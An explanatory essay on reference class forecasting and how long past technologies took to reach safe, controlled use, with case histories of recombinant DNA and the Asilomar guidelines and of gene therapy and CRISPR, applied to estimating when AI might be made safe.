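# How long powerful technologies took to come under safe control, and what that implies for AI

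## Reference classes and the dates that have to be measured

Many technologies took decades to get from a scientific discovery to precise and acceptably safe use. In genetics, about seventy years separate the discovery of DNA's double-helix structure from the first approved treatment that edits a patient's genes. Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) use histories like this one to estimate when AI will become powerful enough to transform society. Others use them to argue about how long researchers would need to make such AI safe. The genetics example raises the question of whether AI safety should also be expected to take about seventy years.

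The seventy-year figure for genetics cannot settle the question alone, because genetics may have been unusually slow or quick and may resemble AI in few of the ways that matter. The figure also depends on which events start and end the count, and equally defensible choices can add or remove decades.

### The outside view

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes two kinds of information a forecaster may have. Case data describe the particular thing being forecast, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional data describe how similar things turned out, such as how many copies novels usually sell. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on case data even when those data are scanty and unreliable.

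This habit helps explain why plans run late. A building goes up on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but if ten independent mishaps each have a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one is 40 percent. Planners who consider the risks one at a time overlook this. Kahneman and Tversky proposed asking instead how long such projects usually last. Forecasters now call this the outside view. They predict from how similar cases turned out and set aside the details of the case at hand, which the inside view relies on. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the new one that their outcomes can inform the forecast.

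Kahneman learned the difference while on a team writing a high-school curriculum in Israel, as *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) recounts. Each member wrote down how many months the work would take, and the guesses ranged from 18 to 30. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert to recall comparable teams at the same stage. The expert answered that about 40 percent of them had given up, that the rest had taken seven to ten years, and that this team was, if anything, slightly below average. The expert had already known about those other teams when guessing 30 months or less. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

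Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher at Aalborg University, applied the idea to large transport projects, calling it reference class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a class of past cases broad enough to yield statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison, collects their outcomes into a distribution, then compares the current case with that distribution and adjusts for whatever makes it different. For the UK Department for Transport, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi used a class of 172 completed road projects. On that evidence, a road planner should add 32 percent to the estimated cost if willing to accept a 20 percent risk of overspending, or 15 percent if willing to accept a 50 percent risk. Another firm, Ove Arup, applied the corresponding figure for rail to a planned tram line in Edinburgh and concluded that the project needed £400 million for an 80 percent chance of staying within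 budget, compared with the roughly £320 million its promoter had allowed.

The adjustment for the particular case has some mathematics behind it. Kahneman and Tversky held that an expert's hunch should count only as far as such hunches have proved reliable:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (hunch − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. In one example, a publisher expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. Given any two manuscripts, the publisher can pick the better seller 80 percent of the time, which Kahneman and Tversky convert into a rough ρ of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. Knowing about the particular case narrows the range of plausible outcomes even less than it moves the estimate. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for one case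 equals the range for its class multiplied by √(1 − ρ²), so a correlation of 0.4 narrows it by only 8 percent. Anyone's hunches about the dates of new technologies are very unlikely to be as good as the publisher's. If they are not, a forecaster who follows the formula stays near the class average and keeps nearly all of the spread.

Adjusting a forecast can also restore the optimism that the method removes. According to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), this may happen when planners judge their own project less risky than its class without objective evidence. Flyvbjerg similarly says managers may use a smaller correction only if they can show that they estimate costs significantly better than their predecessors did. The claim that AI developers will learn from mistakes faster than aircraft engineers did is an adjustment of this kind, and although it may be true, it needs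 its own evidence.

Kahneman and Tversky noted in 1977 that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedures. Flyvbjerg, who wrote later and helped design the British scheme, is more confident that the approach works and cites experiments. In one, new college students expected on average to do better than 84 percent of their peers. A second group, who had first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores, gave ratings 20 percent lower. This is evidence that the outside view tempers optimism about grades, but the experiment didn't test forecasts about technologies that take half a century.

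Kahneman and Tversky listed the date of an effective cure for leukemia among the questions that are essentially unique, where an expert has little to go on besides the details of the case. The question of when AI will be safe is similar. Flyvbjerg conceded that a good reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes. Anyone who applies the outside view to AI safety has only a handful of technologies to work with, whereas the road planners had 172 projects.

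People now also use the phrase "outside view" for much looser reasoning. *Taboo "Outside View"*, a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, lists many different habits that people defend under that name and recommends dropping the term. Reference class forecasting proper means estimating an event's probability from how often similar events occurred in similar situations. Flyvbjerg's results support that practice, but they don't support loose analogies that people also call the "outside view".

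### One event, many classes

Any event belongs to many classes, which can give different probabilities for the same event. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates it with a familiar puzzle. Alfred went to a rodeo where only 10 of the 1,000 people present had paid, so as a member of the crowd he has a 0.99 probability of having dodged the fee. But Alfred is a former Boy Scout, and nine of the ten former scouts present paid, which lowers the probability to 0.1. He is also Canadian, and two of the three Canadians present paid, which makes it 0.33. All three figures are based on correct counts. The narrowest class, Canadian former scouts, doesn't help because Alfred is its only member.

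Roth and Tolbert argue that the reference class problem shrinks for anyone who makes predictions in bulk, as a life insurer does. When two statistical models disagree about a large group of customers, the insurer can check what happened to them and correct whichever model was wrong. Someone forecasting a single event can't do this. Bringing AI under safe control is a single event, so the choice of reference class has to rest on an argument about which similarities matter.

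Several reference classes could fit the problem of making AI safe. It resembles making aircraft safe, because engineers want a machine to stop failing. It resembles medicine, because the people doing the work may not fully understand the system they are changing. It is also partly a problem of software security and partly one of restraint among rivals, as with nuclear weapons. Davidson (2021) also had to choose reference classes in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a forecast of when AI will arrive. His included ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build, and developments that transformed work and society. He called such choices highly subjective, and his estimates of the chance of human-level AI by 2036 ranged from 1 to 18 percent across the settings he found plausible.

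Past forecasts of AI are another reference class, one that tests the forecasters rather than the technology. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed early predictions, including a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered, 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent thought it would take longer. The first two periods ended in 1992 and 2022, so on any ordinary reading more than half of the group were too optimistic. Such forecasts are limited evidence that AI always comes later than experts think, because Muehlhauser also found that people exaggerate the early hype and that about 70 percent of the forecasts in one much-used collection came from three groups. Forecasters who share a background tend to share their errors, so a hundred such forecasts may be worth only a few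 independent ones.

Forecasters can abuse this freedom by picking a reference class that gives the answer they want, such as medicine for a long wait or a technology that matured quickly for a short one. But if they reject every class, they have only the inside view, which led Kahneman's team to its far too short estimate of 18 to 30 months. It seems better to try several classes, explain why each resembles AI, and treat the disagreement among them as part of the uncertainty.

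### Four dates and two durations

The cases need a common measure before anyone can collect outcomes, because several events could mark the start of the count for each technology and several could mark the end. Four dates cover most of what people mean by "How long did it take?", and two durations can be calculated from them. The years in the table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
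| Discovery | Scientists establish the fact that makes the technology possible | 1900 |
| Demonstration | The technology first works at all | 1915 |
| First use | Someone first uses it for a practical purpose outside the laboratory | 1925 |
| Controlled use | From here on it reliably does what people intend, and its harms stay within a stated, accepted level | 1960 |
| Time to controlled use | Years from discovery to controlled use | 60 years |
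| Gap between use and control | Years from first use to controlled use | 35 years |

The gap between use and control matters more for safety than the total time a field takes to reach control, because during that gap people are exposed to a technology that nobody has yet mastered. A field may take sixty years in all and harm very few people if it spends most of those years in the laboratory.

The same hypothetical history gives different durations depending on which dates a writer chooses. Starting at the demonstration rather than the discovery gives 45 years to controlled use instead of 60. Stopping at first use, as popular accounts of inventions often do, gives 25 years from discovery and leaves out the whole period of danger.

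For AI, the choice of start date alone moves the result by decades. Davidson mostly starts his count in 1956, when a meeting at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field, but he also tries 2000. If AI needs the same seventy years as genetics, that period ends in 2026 when counted from 1956 and in 2070 when counted from 2000. Neither year marks a discovery comparable to that of the double helix. The Dartmouth meeting started a research effort but established no scientific fact on which later AI rests.

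The end date is just as open to dispute. Dating controlled use requires stating how much harm is acceptable, and a stricter limit gives a later date. The approval of a gene-editing treatment shows that regulators accepted one product for certain patients. Someone who requires routine, reliable editing for most inherited diseases would have to conclude that genetics has not yet reached controlled use.

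A technology that has not reached controlled use is an unfinished case. We know only its minimum duration, and it may never reach controlled use. Leaving such cases out makes control seem to have come faster than it did. Suppose two technologies took 30 and 40 years, and a third remains uncontrolled after 80. The two finished cases average 35 years, but all three average at least 50. Kahneman's curriculum expert avoided this mistake by mentioning the teams that gave up as well as the seven to ten years that the others needed.

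### When AI arrives and when it is safe

Writers on AI often conflate forecasts of the year transformative AI will arrive with forecasts of the year people will be able to use it safely. Davidson's percentages, for instance, are only about arrival, so they don't provide a schedule for safety.

In *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, a 2016 post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effect, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The comparison with the industrial revolution has become the usual yardstick, but it is imprecise. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*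 (2019) discusses Karnofsky's own examples, such as AI that outperforms humans in a wide array of jobs, and argues that it is far from obvious when such advances would amount to a change on that scale. Davidson instead forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. That is a threshold of ability, and society might change enormously before AI crosses it or only some years afterwards. Two forecasts of "when AI arrives" can therefore differ by years just because they predict different events.

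Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It is a large part of controlled use, but not all of it. A perfectly aligned system would still do harm if the person controlling it intended harm, so the date when alignment is solved is at best an early estimate of when AI will be safe.

The danger depends on whether transformative AI arrives before we can control it, and on how far apart the two dates are. If it arrives in 2040 and controlled use follows in 2060, the world spends twenty years with a technology it hasn't mastered. If researchers achieve control by 2035, there is no such period. A single best guess for each date can also mislead. If independent forecasts for arrival and control both center on 2050, each uncertain by decades, the odds that arrival comes first are still roughly even. Ordinary AI products have already arrived before control, since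 people use them every day while their makers are still working on their safety. It is still unclear how much more powerful the systems will become before that work catches up.

Whether a later arrival would be safer depends on when researchers can start learning how to control transformative AI. If they can learn what they need from theory and weaker systems, the work goes on whatever the arrival date, and each year of delay shortens the gap between arrival and safe control by a year. If they can learn it only from transformative systems already in use, delay postpones safe control by as much as it postpones arrival, and the gap doesn't change.

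## Recombinant DNA, from the double helix to the first engineered drug

Recombinant DNA, a technique that joins pieces of DNA from different organisms, led to a drug in less than half the seventy years that gene editing took. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria to which biologists had given the gene for it. The technique's development is also the best-known case of scientists restricting their own work before it had hurt anyone.

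### From the double helix to bacterial insulin

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for one protein. In 1953, James Watson and Francis Crick worked out DNA's structure. It has two strands whose chemical units, called bases, pair in a fixed way, A with T and C with G. Each strand can therefore serve as a template for the other, which suggested how cells copy their genes. Biologists still couldn't read the instructions or move them.

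In the 1960s, biologists worked out the genetic code, in which each group of three bases specifies one building block of a protein. Nearly all living things use the same code, so a bacterium with a human gene should in principle be able to make the human protein, but nobody yet knew how to get the gene into the bacterium.

Restriction enzymes, which cut DNA only at particular sequences of bases, were part of the answer. By August 1971, Daniel Nathans was using one of the first of these enzymes to cut up the DNA of a monkey virus called SV40, according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from SV40 to DNA from bacteria. Berg recalled in an interview for Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) that his method needed many enzymes and great skill, and that most biologists expected few others to use it.

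A newly isolated enzyme, EcoRI, soon made the job easy. It cuts DNA at the sequence GAATTC, cutting the two strands four bases apart, which leaves a short single-stranded tail, AATT, on each end. These tails, which biologists call sticky ends, pair with one another, so any two pieces of DNA that EcoRI has cut will stick together, whatever organisms they came from. Another enzyme can then seal the joint.

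To copy the joined DNA, they needed something to carry it into a living cell. Many bacteria have small loops of DNA, called plasmids, separate from the main chromosome. EcoRI opens the loop, a foreign fragment with matching ends fits into the gap, and a bacterium takes up the closed loop. Whenever that bacterium divides, both daughter cells get a copy, so a single cell can give rise to billions that carry the new gene. The foreign piece is usually one gene or less, in a cell with thousands of its own. The result is therefore not half bacterium and half frog, as Talbot explained in 1983 in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

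By the summer of 1973 Herbert Boyer, in San Francisco, and Stanley Cohen, at Stanford, had joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics and put the hybrid into *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium. Biologists could now copy almost any piece of DNA they could cut out. Getting bacteria to turn an animal's gene into a useful protein was harder. In experiments reported by 1974, bacteria carrying toad DNA had got only as far as making RNA, the intermediate between a gene and its protein. Over the following years researchers got bacteria to make mammalian hormones, including insulin. Human trials of the bacterial insulin began in 1980, two years before it was approved. Researchers were still far from being able to repair a faulty gene inside a patient.

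### The alarm over a tumor virus

Berg joined the DNA because he wanted to use SV40 to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, also wanted to know whether the virus's DNA would reproduce inside bacteria. In June 1971 Mertz described the plans at a course at Cold Spring Harbor, a research center on Long Island, and one of the teachers, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. SV40 caused tumors in hamsters and made human cells in a dish look like tumor cells, and Berg's group was proposing to put the virus's genes into a species of bacterium that lives in the human intestine.

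The feared accident would begin with a laboratory worker swallowing some of the bacteria. This could easily happen because biologists still sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug in between. The bacteria might then settle in the gut and multiply. Because plasmids can pass from one bacterium to another, the viral genes might spread to ordinary gut bacteria, and through them to other people. If the genes caused cancer, the victims might include people who had never been near a laboratory. Every step was conjecture, but nobody could rule any of them out or recall the bacteria once they had spread.

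Berg consulted colleagues and by that autumn had put off inserting the hybrid into *E. coli*. He also arranged a meeting on tumor viruses in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. About 100 scientists reviewed the evidence there and found no proof that any of the viruses caused cancer in people. Early polio vaccine had accidentally exposed people to SV40 because its makers grew it in contaminated monkey cells, and the available information on several million recipients showed no change in cancer rates. Many participants left the meeting less worried about natural viruses, but its proceedings did not mention recombinant DNA.

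Five months later, at a research conference in New Hampshire, Boyer described what EcoRI could do. Someone in the audience called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Two researchers asked for a discussion of the hazards, and the next morning the attendees voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study them. The Academy put Berg in charge of a committee, which met for a day in April 1974 and published a letter that July.

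The committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first was giving bacteria new plasmids that would add antibiotic resistance or toxin production to strains that lacked those traits. The second was joining DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. The committee also asked scientists to think carefully before joining any animal DNA to a plasmid, and called for an international conference. No law backed the request, and some scientists disagreed with it, but Grace found that everyone seems to have complied. The pause lasted about seven months.

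### Asilomar and the containment rules

The conference met at Asilomar in February 1975. Its 155 participants included 51 from outside the United States and 21 journalists, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. An overwhelming majority supported letting most of the research resume under precautions. The organizers' report may make the agreement look firmer than it was. Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against the organizers' document, and Cohen later said that people who disagreed had been afraid to speak.

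In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the organizers set out precautions that matched the strength of containment to the estimated risk. Work with DNA from warm-blooded animals, especially primates, called for more protection than work with DNA from cold-blooded ones, because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. A few experiments, such as copying genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous microbes, seemed too dangerous to do with the facilities of the time. The organizers admitted that they were largely guessing, because little was known about whether laboratory bacteria survived outside the lab, and nothing was known about whether bacteria carrying animal DNA could infect higher organisms.

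The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, turned these principles into guidelines. They took effect at its own laboratories and those of its grantees on June 23, 1976, the day of their release (NIH, 1976). The guidelines were stricter than what the scientists had agreed at Asilomar, according to the Federal Register notice *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

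The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added enclosed safety cabinets for certain operations. P3 required the whole room to draw air inward so that nothing could drift out, and P4 required scientists to work through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

Biological containment, which Talbot considered a major advance to come out of Asilomar, meant using bacteria that would die if they escaped. The lowest grade was K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories since the 1920s, with approved plasmids or viruses as carriers. For the two higher grades, researchers crippled K-12 further, for instance by making it depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature or leaving it sensitive to sunlight and to the bile acids of the gut. They had to submit data on its survival before NIH would approve it. The guidelines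 specified a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment for each kind of experiment. Cabinets and airflow made it less likely that anyone would swallow the bacteria, and crippling made the bacteria less likely to survive if someone did.

The guidelines applied only to researchers with federal funding. Sixteen bills on recombinant DNA came before Congress in 1977, several of them meant to cover industry too, but by Talbot's account none reached the floor of either house. Companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. Some towns acted on their own. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents, including a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business, studied the question. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the work proceed with a few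 extra restrictions.

### How fast the rules were relaxed

Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director who issued the guidelines, thought they clearly needed revision within six months. His main regret in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* is that the molecular biologists who wrote the rules had not brought in specialists in infection, who had a better idea of how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic germ. Experts who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen.

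Even so, the first revision did not take effect until January 1979. NIH had included no procedure for changing the guidelines, and it had to produce an environmental impact statement, fight two lawsuits and hold public hearings. The guidelines barely changed for two and a half years, although NIH had the Falmouth experts' conclusion for roughly the last eighteen months of that time.

NIH then loosened the restrictions quickly, in steps that Johnson (1982) lists in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. The 1979 rules lowered containment requirements, exempted the least worrying experiments and, this time, set a procedure for further changes. In January 1980 NIH relaxed the requirements for many experiments with the K-12 strain, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research from the guidelines. About 80 percent of all studies used that strain, so within about five years of first issuing the rules,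 NIH had lifted them from most of the field. David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organizers, proposed turning the remaining rules into a voluntary code. In 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

Some of the evidence for relaxing the restrictions came from experiments. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, tested the bare DNA of a rodent tumor virus. Very small doses could infect mice when injected, but the DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at causing infection than the whole virus. Animals that ate microgram amounts did not become infected. This made one step in the feared scenario, infection from swallowing viral DNA, seem less likely. But the result covers only one virus in rodents, and bare DNA differs from living bacteria that keep making more of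 it.

Talbot reported that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones over ten years, and nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. The earliest years provide weaker evidence that restrictions on the work were unnecessary, because many of the laboratories were following those restrictions at the time.

### Whether caution worked or the hazard was small

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published Grace's study to find out whether the usual account of Asilomar as a success was true. MIRI's *New report* (2015) says people sometimes cite Asilomar as a case of scientists who foresaw a danger and reduced it. On this account, the pause and the guidelines kept a dangerous technology in check until biologists understood it. The rival account is that there was very little danger, so the precautions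 mostly wasted time. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon came to regard the attempt at self-regulation as a mistake.

Grace concluded that the dangers the conference was meant to prevent were almost nonexistent, but left open whether the scientists should have known that. Berg later said that "we overestimated the risks", but that without data the scientists were sensible to be cautious. Many of his colleagues disagree, pointing out that bacteria take up foreign DNA in nature all the time, but biologists did not know this in 1975. According to Berg, members of the 1974 committee thought the experiments probably carried little or no risk, though none of them would have put the probability at zero. On that view, seven months was a small delay in exchange for learning more. The guidelines delayed research for much longer, a couple of years as Watson remembered it.

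The best evidence for choosing between the two accounts would come from cases where containment was weak or missing. If containment had been preventing accidents, they should have become more common once NIH relaxed the rules and the number of experiments grew, but they didn't. In 2004, Berg wrote that he knew of no documented harm to public health after hundreds of millions of experiments. Counting how often altered bacteria escaped from laboratories would also help, because frequent escapes without illness would mean containment could not explain the good record. Grace suggested such a count but did not do one.

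George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, and colleagues later tested the crippled strains, which typically lacked a gene for making some nutrient they needed. Ordinary *E. coli* still make that nutrient, and when the researchers broke such cells open nearby, the crippled bacteria fed on the contents and survived. The biological barrier was weaker than its designers had believed, and still nothing went wrong, so the small-hazard account looks right for everyday work with K-12. The long safety record is much weaker evidence about the experiments that scientists deferred as too dangerous, such as copying genes for powerful toxins, because few laboratories have done them casually. To find out how dangerous those were, researchers would have to build the organisms under the strictest containment and test them on animals.

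Church's result also counts against the claim that Asilomar would have saved people if the danger had been real. Grace gives a hypothetical case in which organisms escape about once a month and safety rules halve the chance of an outbreak. The rules halve the harm if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but if it would immediately devastate civilization, they delay the disaster by only about a month.

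The precautions did have other benefits. Many newcomers to molecular biology had little training in handling microbes, and the rules forced them to learn. Berg also believed that the scientists' openness earned them public trust.

### What Asilomar left out

Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out discussion of using the new techniques to engineer human beings or in weapons. The organizers thought that questions of value would muddle a technical discussion and that they had no influence over germ warfare. The program did include a session on ethical and legal concerns. A law professor's talk on who might be liable if someone got hurt seems to have moved the audience most.

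Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, complained that the participants had considered only hazards from experiments they wanted to do, and had ignored commercial uses and deliberate misuse. Later events support his criticism about weapons. One of the conference's own working groups had called military applications perhaps the greatest danger and urged a ban by treaty. In June 1982 the NIH advisory committee declined to add a prohibition to the guidelines, reasoning that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered such work. The Soviet Union had joined that convention, but after the country collapsed it emerged that Soviet scientists had used recombinant DNA to engineer weapons. A ban in the NIH guidelines would hardly have stopped them, since the guidelines did not apply in the Soviet Union. Baltimore has argued that natural germs remain more promising as weapons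 than engineered ones. If he is right, the omission did less damage, though that does not excuse it.

Grace studied Asilomar for lessons about preparing for AI, but its narrow focus also limits those lessons. Grace asked whether anyone there had acted against a danger expected fifteen or more years later, as many people working on AI risk were trying to do, and found little sign of it. The scientists were dealing with experiments they could already perform. The episode is good evidence that researchers will stop for an immediate, specific danger, at least when leading figures in a small field ask them to, but weak evidence about a distant danger or a crowded industry. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that competition and commercial pressure would make a similar voluntary agreement harder today. The same doubt applies to recent proposals to slow AI.

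### The four dates

Recombinant DNA came into practical use and under control at about the same time. By 1982, most laboratory work was exempt from the rules, researchers had encountered no hazard, and regulators had approved the first drug made with the technology.

| Date | Year | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1953 | Watson and Crick describe the double helix |
| Demonstration | 1973 | Cohen and Boyer copy joined DNA in bacteria |
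| First use | 1982 | Regulators approve bacterial human insulin |
| Controlled use | 1982 | The same approval, with most laboratory work already exempt from the rules |

Recombinant DNA took 29 years to reach controlled use, with no gap between first use and control. Counting the 1980 insulin trials as first use would make the gap two years. Measuring from first use also leaves out the decade of laboratory work before 1982, when the feared accident would have happened. The dates cover only accidents. If controlled use also required keeping the technique out of weapons, recombinant DNA would not yet qualify, because of the Soviet program.

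## Gene therapy and genome editing, from first trials to treated patients

The first drug made by engineered bacteria came 29 years after the discovery of the double helix. Changing genes inside a living patient took about 70 years, and doctors can still do it for only a few diseases. The accidents that worried biologists at Asilomar never happened, but gene therapy, which treats disease by adding or altering genes in a patient's own cells, has killed some patients and given others cancer.

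### Why patients are harder than bacteria

A biologist can put a gene into bacteria successfully even if almost none of the cells take it up. If the plasmid also carries resistance to an antibiotic, the drug kills the cells without it, and the survivors multiply. A doctor can't kill off every part of a patient where the procedure failed, so the gene has to get into a large share of the right cells, often billions of them, without seriously damaging any.

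The first difficulty is getting DNA into human cells. Researchers usually load it into a virus, called a vector, from which they have removed the genes it needs to reproduce. Vectors reach some organs much better than others, and results in animals do not always hold in people. In mice that lacked a liver enzyme called OTC, one vector raised the enzyme's activity to 80 to 90 percent of the level in control animals. When researchers tried the approach in people, the vector reached about 1 percent of liver cells, according to *Adenoviral Vectors for Gene Therapy of Hereditary Diseases*.

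Where the new gene lands also matters. Retroviruses insert it into the cell's chromosomes, so both daughter cells inherit it when the cell divides, but researchers can't choose the spot. If the new gene lands beside a gene that controls growth, it can switch that gene on and start a cancer. Other viruses leave the new gene outside the chromosomes, which largely avoids this danger, but dividing tissue gradually loses it.

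The immune system attacks a virus used in gene therapy as it would an infection, and the reaction to a dose of trillions of particles can be fatal. Genome editing, which changes the DNA already in the cell, also risks cutting it in the wrong place.

Doctors can avoid some of this by taking cells out of the body, altering them in a laboratory and returning them. They can test the cells before putting them back, and the patient's organs are never exposed to a large dose of virus. This works for blood and bone marrow, but not for the brain.

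### The first trials and what went wrong

The idea of gene therapy is much older than the tools to carry it out. By 1974 doctors had given two girls with a rare enzyme deficiency a virus that they believed carried the missing gene, but it had no effect (*Regulatory and Scientific Advancements in Gene Therapy*). In 1990 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first trial of a therapeutic gene, in two children with ADA deficiency, who lacked an enzyme that immune cells need to survive. Researchers removed some of the children's white blood cells, used a retrovirus to add the gene and put the cells back. The first patient was a four-year-old girl. Her corrected cells made the enzyme, but she still needed the usual medication (*Progresses towards safe and efficient gene therapy vectors*). The trial therefore showed that a transferred gene could work in a person, but not how much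 it contributed to her health.

Researchers at the time predicted treatments for single-gene diseases in less than a decade, according to *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches*. The death that most damaged the field came near the end of that decade.

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania were testing a gene therapy for deficiency of OTC, an enzyme the liver uses to clear ammonia from the blood. They put the OTC gene into an adenovirus, a relative of the viruses that cause colds, and infused it into the artery that feeds the liver. The trial treated 18 people in six groups, and the highest dose was 300 times the lowest. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of the deficiency, received the highest dose. A severe immune reaction began within 24 hours, and he died of organ failure four days after the infusion.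 Another patient survived the same dose (*Gene therapy for urea cycle defects*).

Two monkeys had died of similar liver damage in earlier tests, according to *CRISPR Gene Therapy*. The FDA later found that the team had used a faulty consent process and had not reported some safety data. The trial also relied on raising the dose in steps, which protects patients only if each person reacts much as the last one did, and Gelsinger reacted far more strongly than the others. He also had little to gain, because diet and drugs were controlling his disease.

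The next setback came in trials for SCID-X1, an inherited immune deficiency. Boys with the condition lack working immune cells from birth and usually die in infancy without treatment. Teams in Paris and London took blood stem cells from 20 patients, added the missing gene with a retrovirus and returned the cells. Many of the boys gained an immune system, but five of the 20 developed leukemia two to six years later (*Gene Therapy for Retinal Degenerative Diseases*), and one of them died. A sixth case appeared after fifteen years. The virus had inserted the added gene near LMO2, a gene that can drive cancer when too active.

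A one-in-four chance of leukemia is terrible, though perhaps still better than the untreated disease. For a boy with a well-matched bone-marrow donor, a transplant, the older treatment, was clearly safer. In January 2003, after the second French case, the FDA halted American trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells. It eased the ban that April (*DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*).

The loss of confidence lasted longer than the ban. According to Stanford Law School's *A fatal reaction*, Gelsinger's death discouraged research for nearly a decade. Companies and investors pulled back, but the Paris team continued treating boys after he died, so the whole field did not stop, although some later reviews describe it that way.

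Researchers spent part of those years redesigning the vectors. They deleted the powerful viral switch that had turned on LMO2, so that the inserted gene relied on a weaker switch of its own. Many moved to adeno-associated virus, or AAV, a small virus that causes no known disease and mostly leaves the gene it carries outside the chromosomes. In 2012 an AAV treatment for adults with a rare disorder of fat metabolism became the first gene therapy approved in Europe. China had approved one for cancer in 2003. The United States first approved a gene therapy for an inherited disease, a form of blindness, in 2017. The eye was a sensible early target because it is small enough to need little virus and is partly shielded from the immune system.

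### How CRISPR works

Adding a working gene can be enough when the patient's body fails to make a protein, but not when it makes a harmful one, because the faulty gene remains. By the 2000s, researchers had tools for editing DNA in place, but they had to design a new protein for every new target. CRISPR replaced most of that work with a short piece of RNA that any laboratory can order from a supplier.

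In nature, CRISPR is part of bacteria's defense against viruses. The editing tool combines Cas9, a protein that cuts DNA, with a guide RNA that determines where it cuts. About twenty letters of the guide match the chosen target. Cas9 binds to a short marker in the DNA, any base followed by two Gs, and pulls the strands apart beside it. If the guide pairs with the exposed strand, Cas9 cuts both strands. The cell then joins the ends, often losing or adding a few letters, which usually disables the gene. If researchers also supply a correct stretch of DNA, the cell may repair the gene by copying that stretch into the gap, but this succeeds less often than disabling the gene.

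In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed in a test tube that a single custom-made guide RNA could direct Cas9 to a chosen DNA sequence. By early 2013 several groups had used Cas9 in human cells.

Twenty letters sound specific enough, and for exact matches they are. The two strands of the human genome offer about 6 billion places to look. In random DNA of that length, the expected number of exact matches next to a marker is

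6 billion ÷ 4²⁰ ÷ 16 ≈ 0.0003

where 4²⁰ is the number of possible twenty-letter sequences and 16 allows for the two Gs. But Cas9 tolerates some mismatches. Allowing up to three wrong letters multiplies the number of acceptable sequences by 32,551, which raises the expected number of sites to about 11. Cas9 would cut few of them in practice. Real genomes are also full of repeats, so researchers have to search for stray cuts in the laboratory. People's DNA varies as well, and a guide that is safe for one patient may have a close match in another. Tests for this, and for damage to whole chromosomes, were among those the FDA proposed in April 2026, according to Goodwin's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Safety Testing for Gene Editing Therapies* (2026).

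### The edited babies and the first approved treatment

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first people with CRISPR edits, twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The embryos had no disease to correct, and doctors already had established ways to keep the father's HIV from infecting the children. The girls therefore bore the risk of stray edits for very little benefit. They could also pass any error on to their own children, which doesn't happen when doctors edit a patient's blood or liver.

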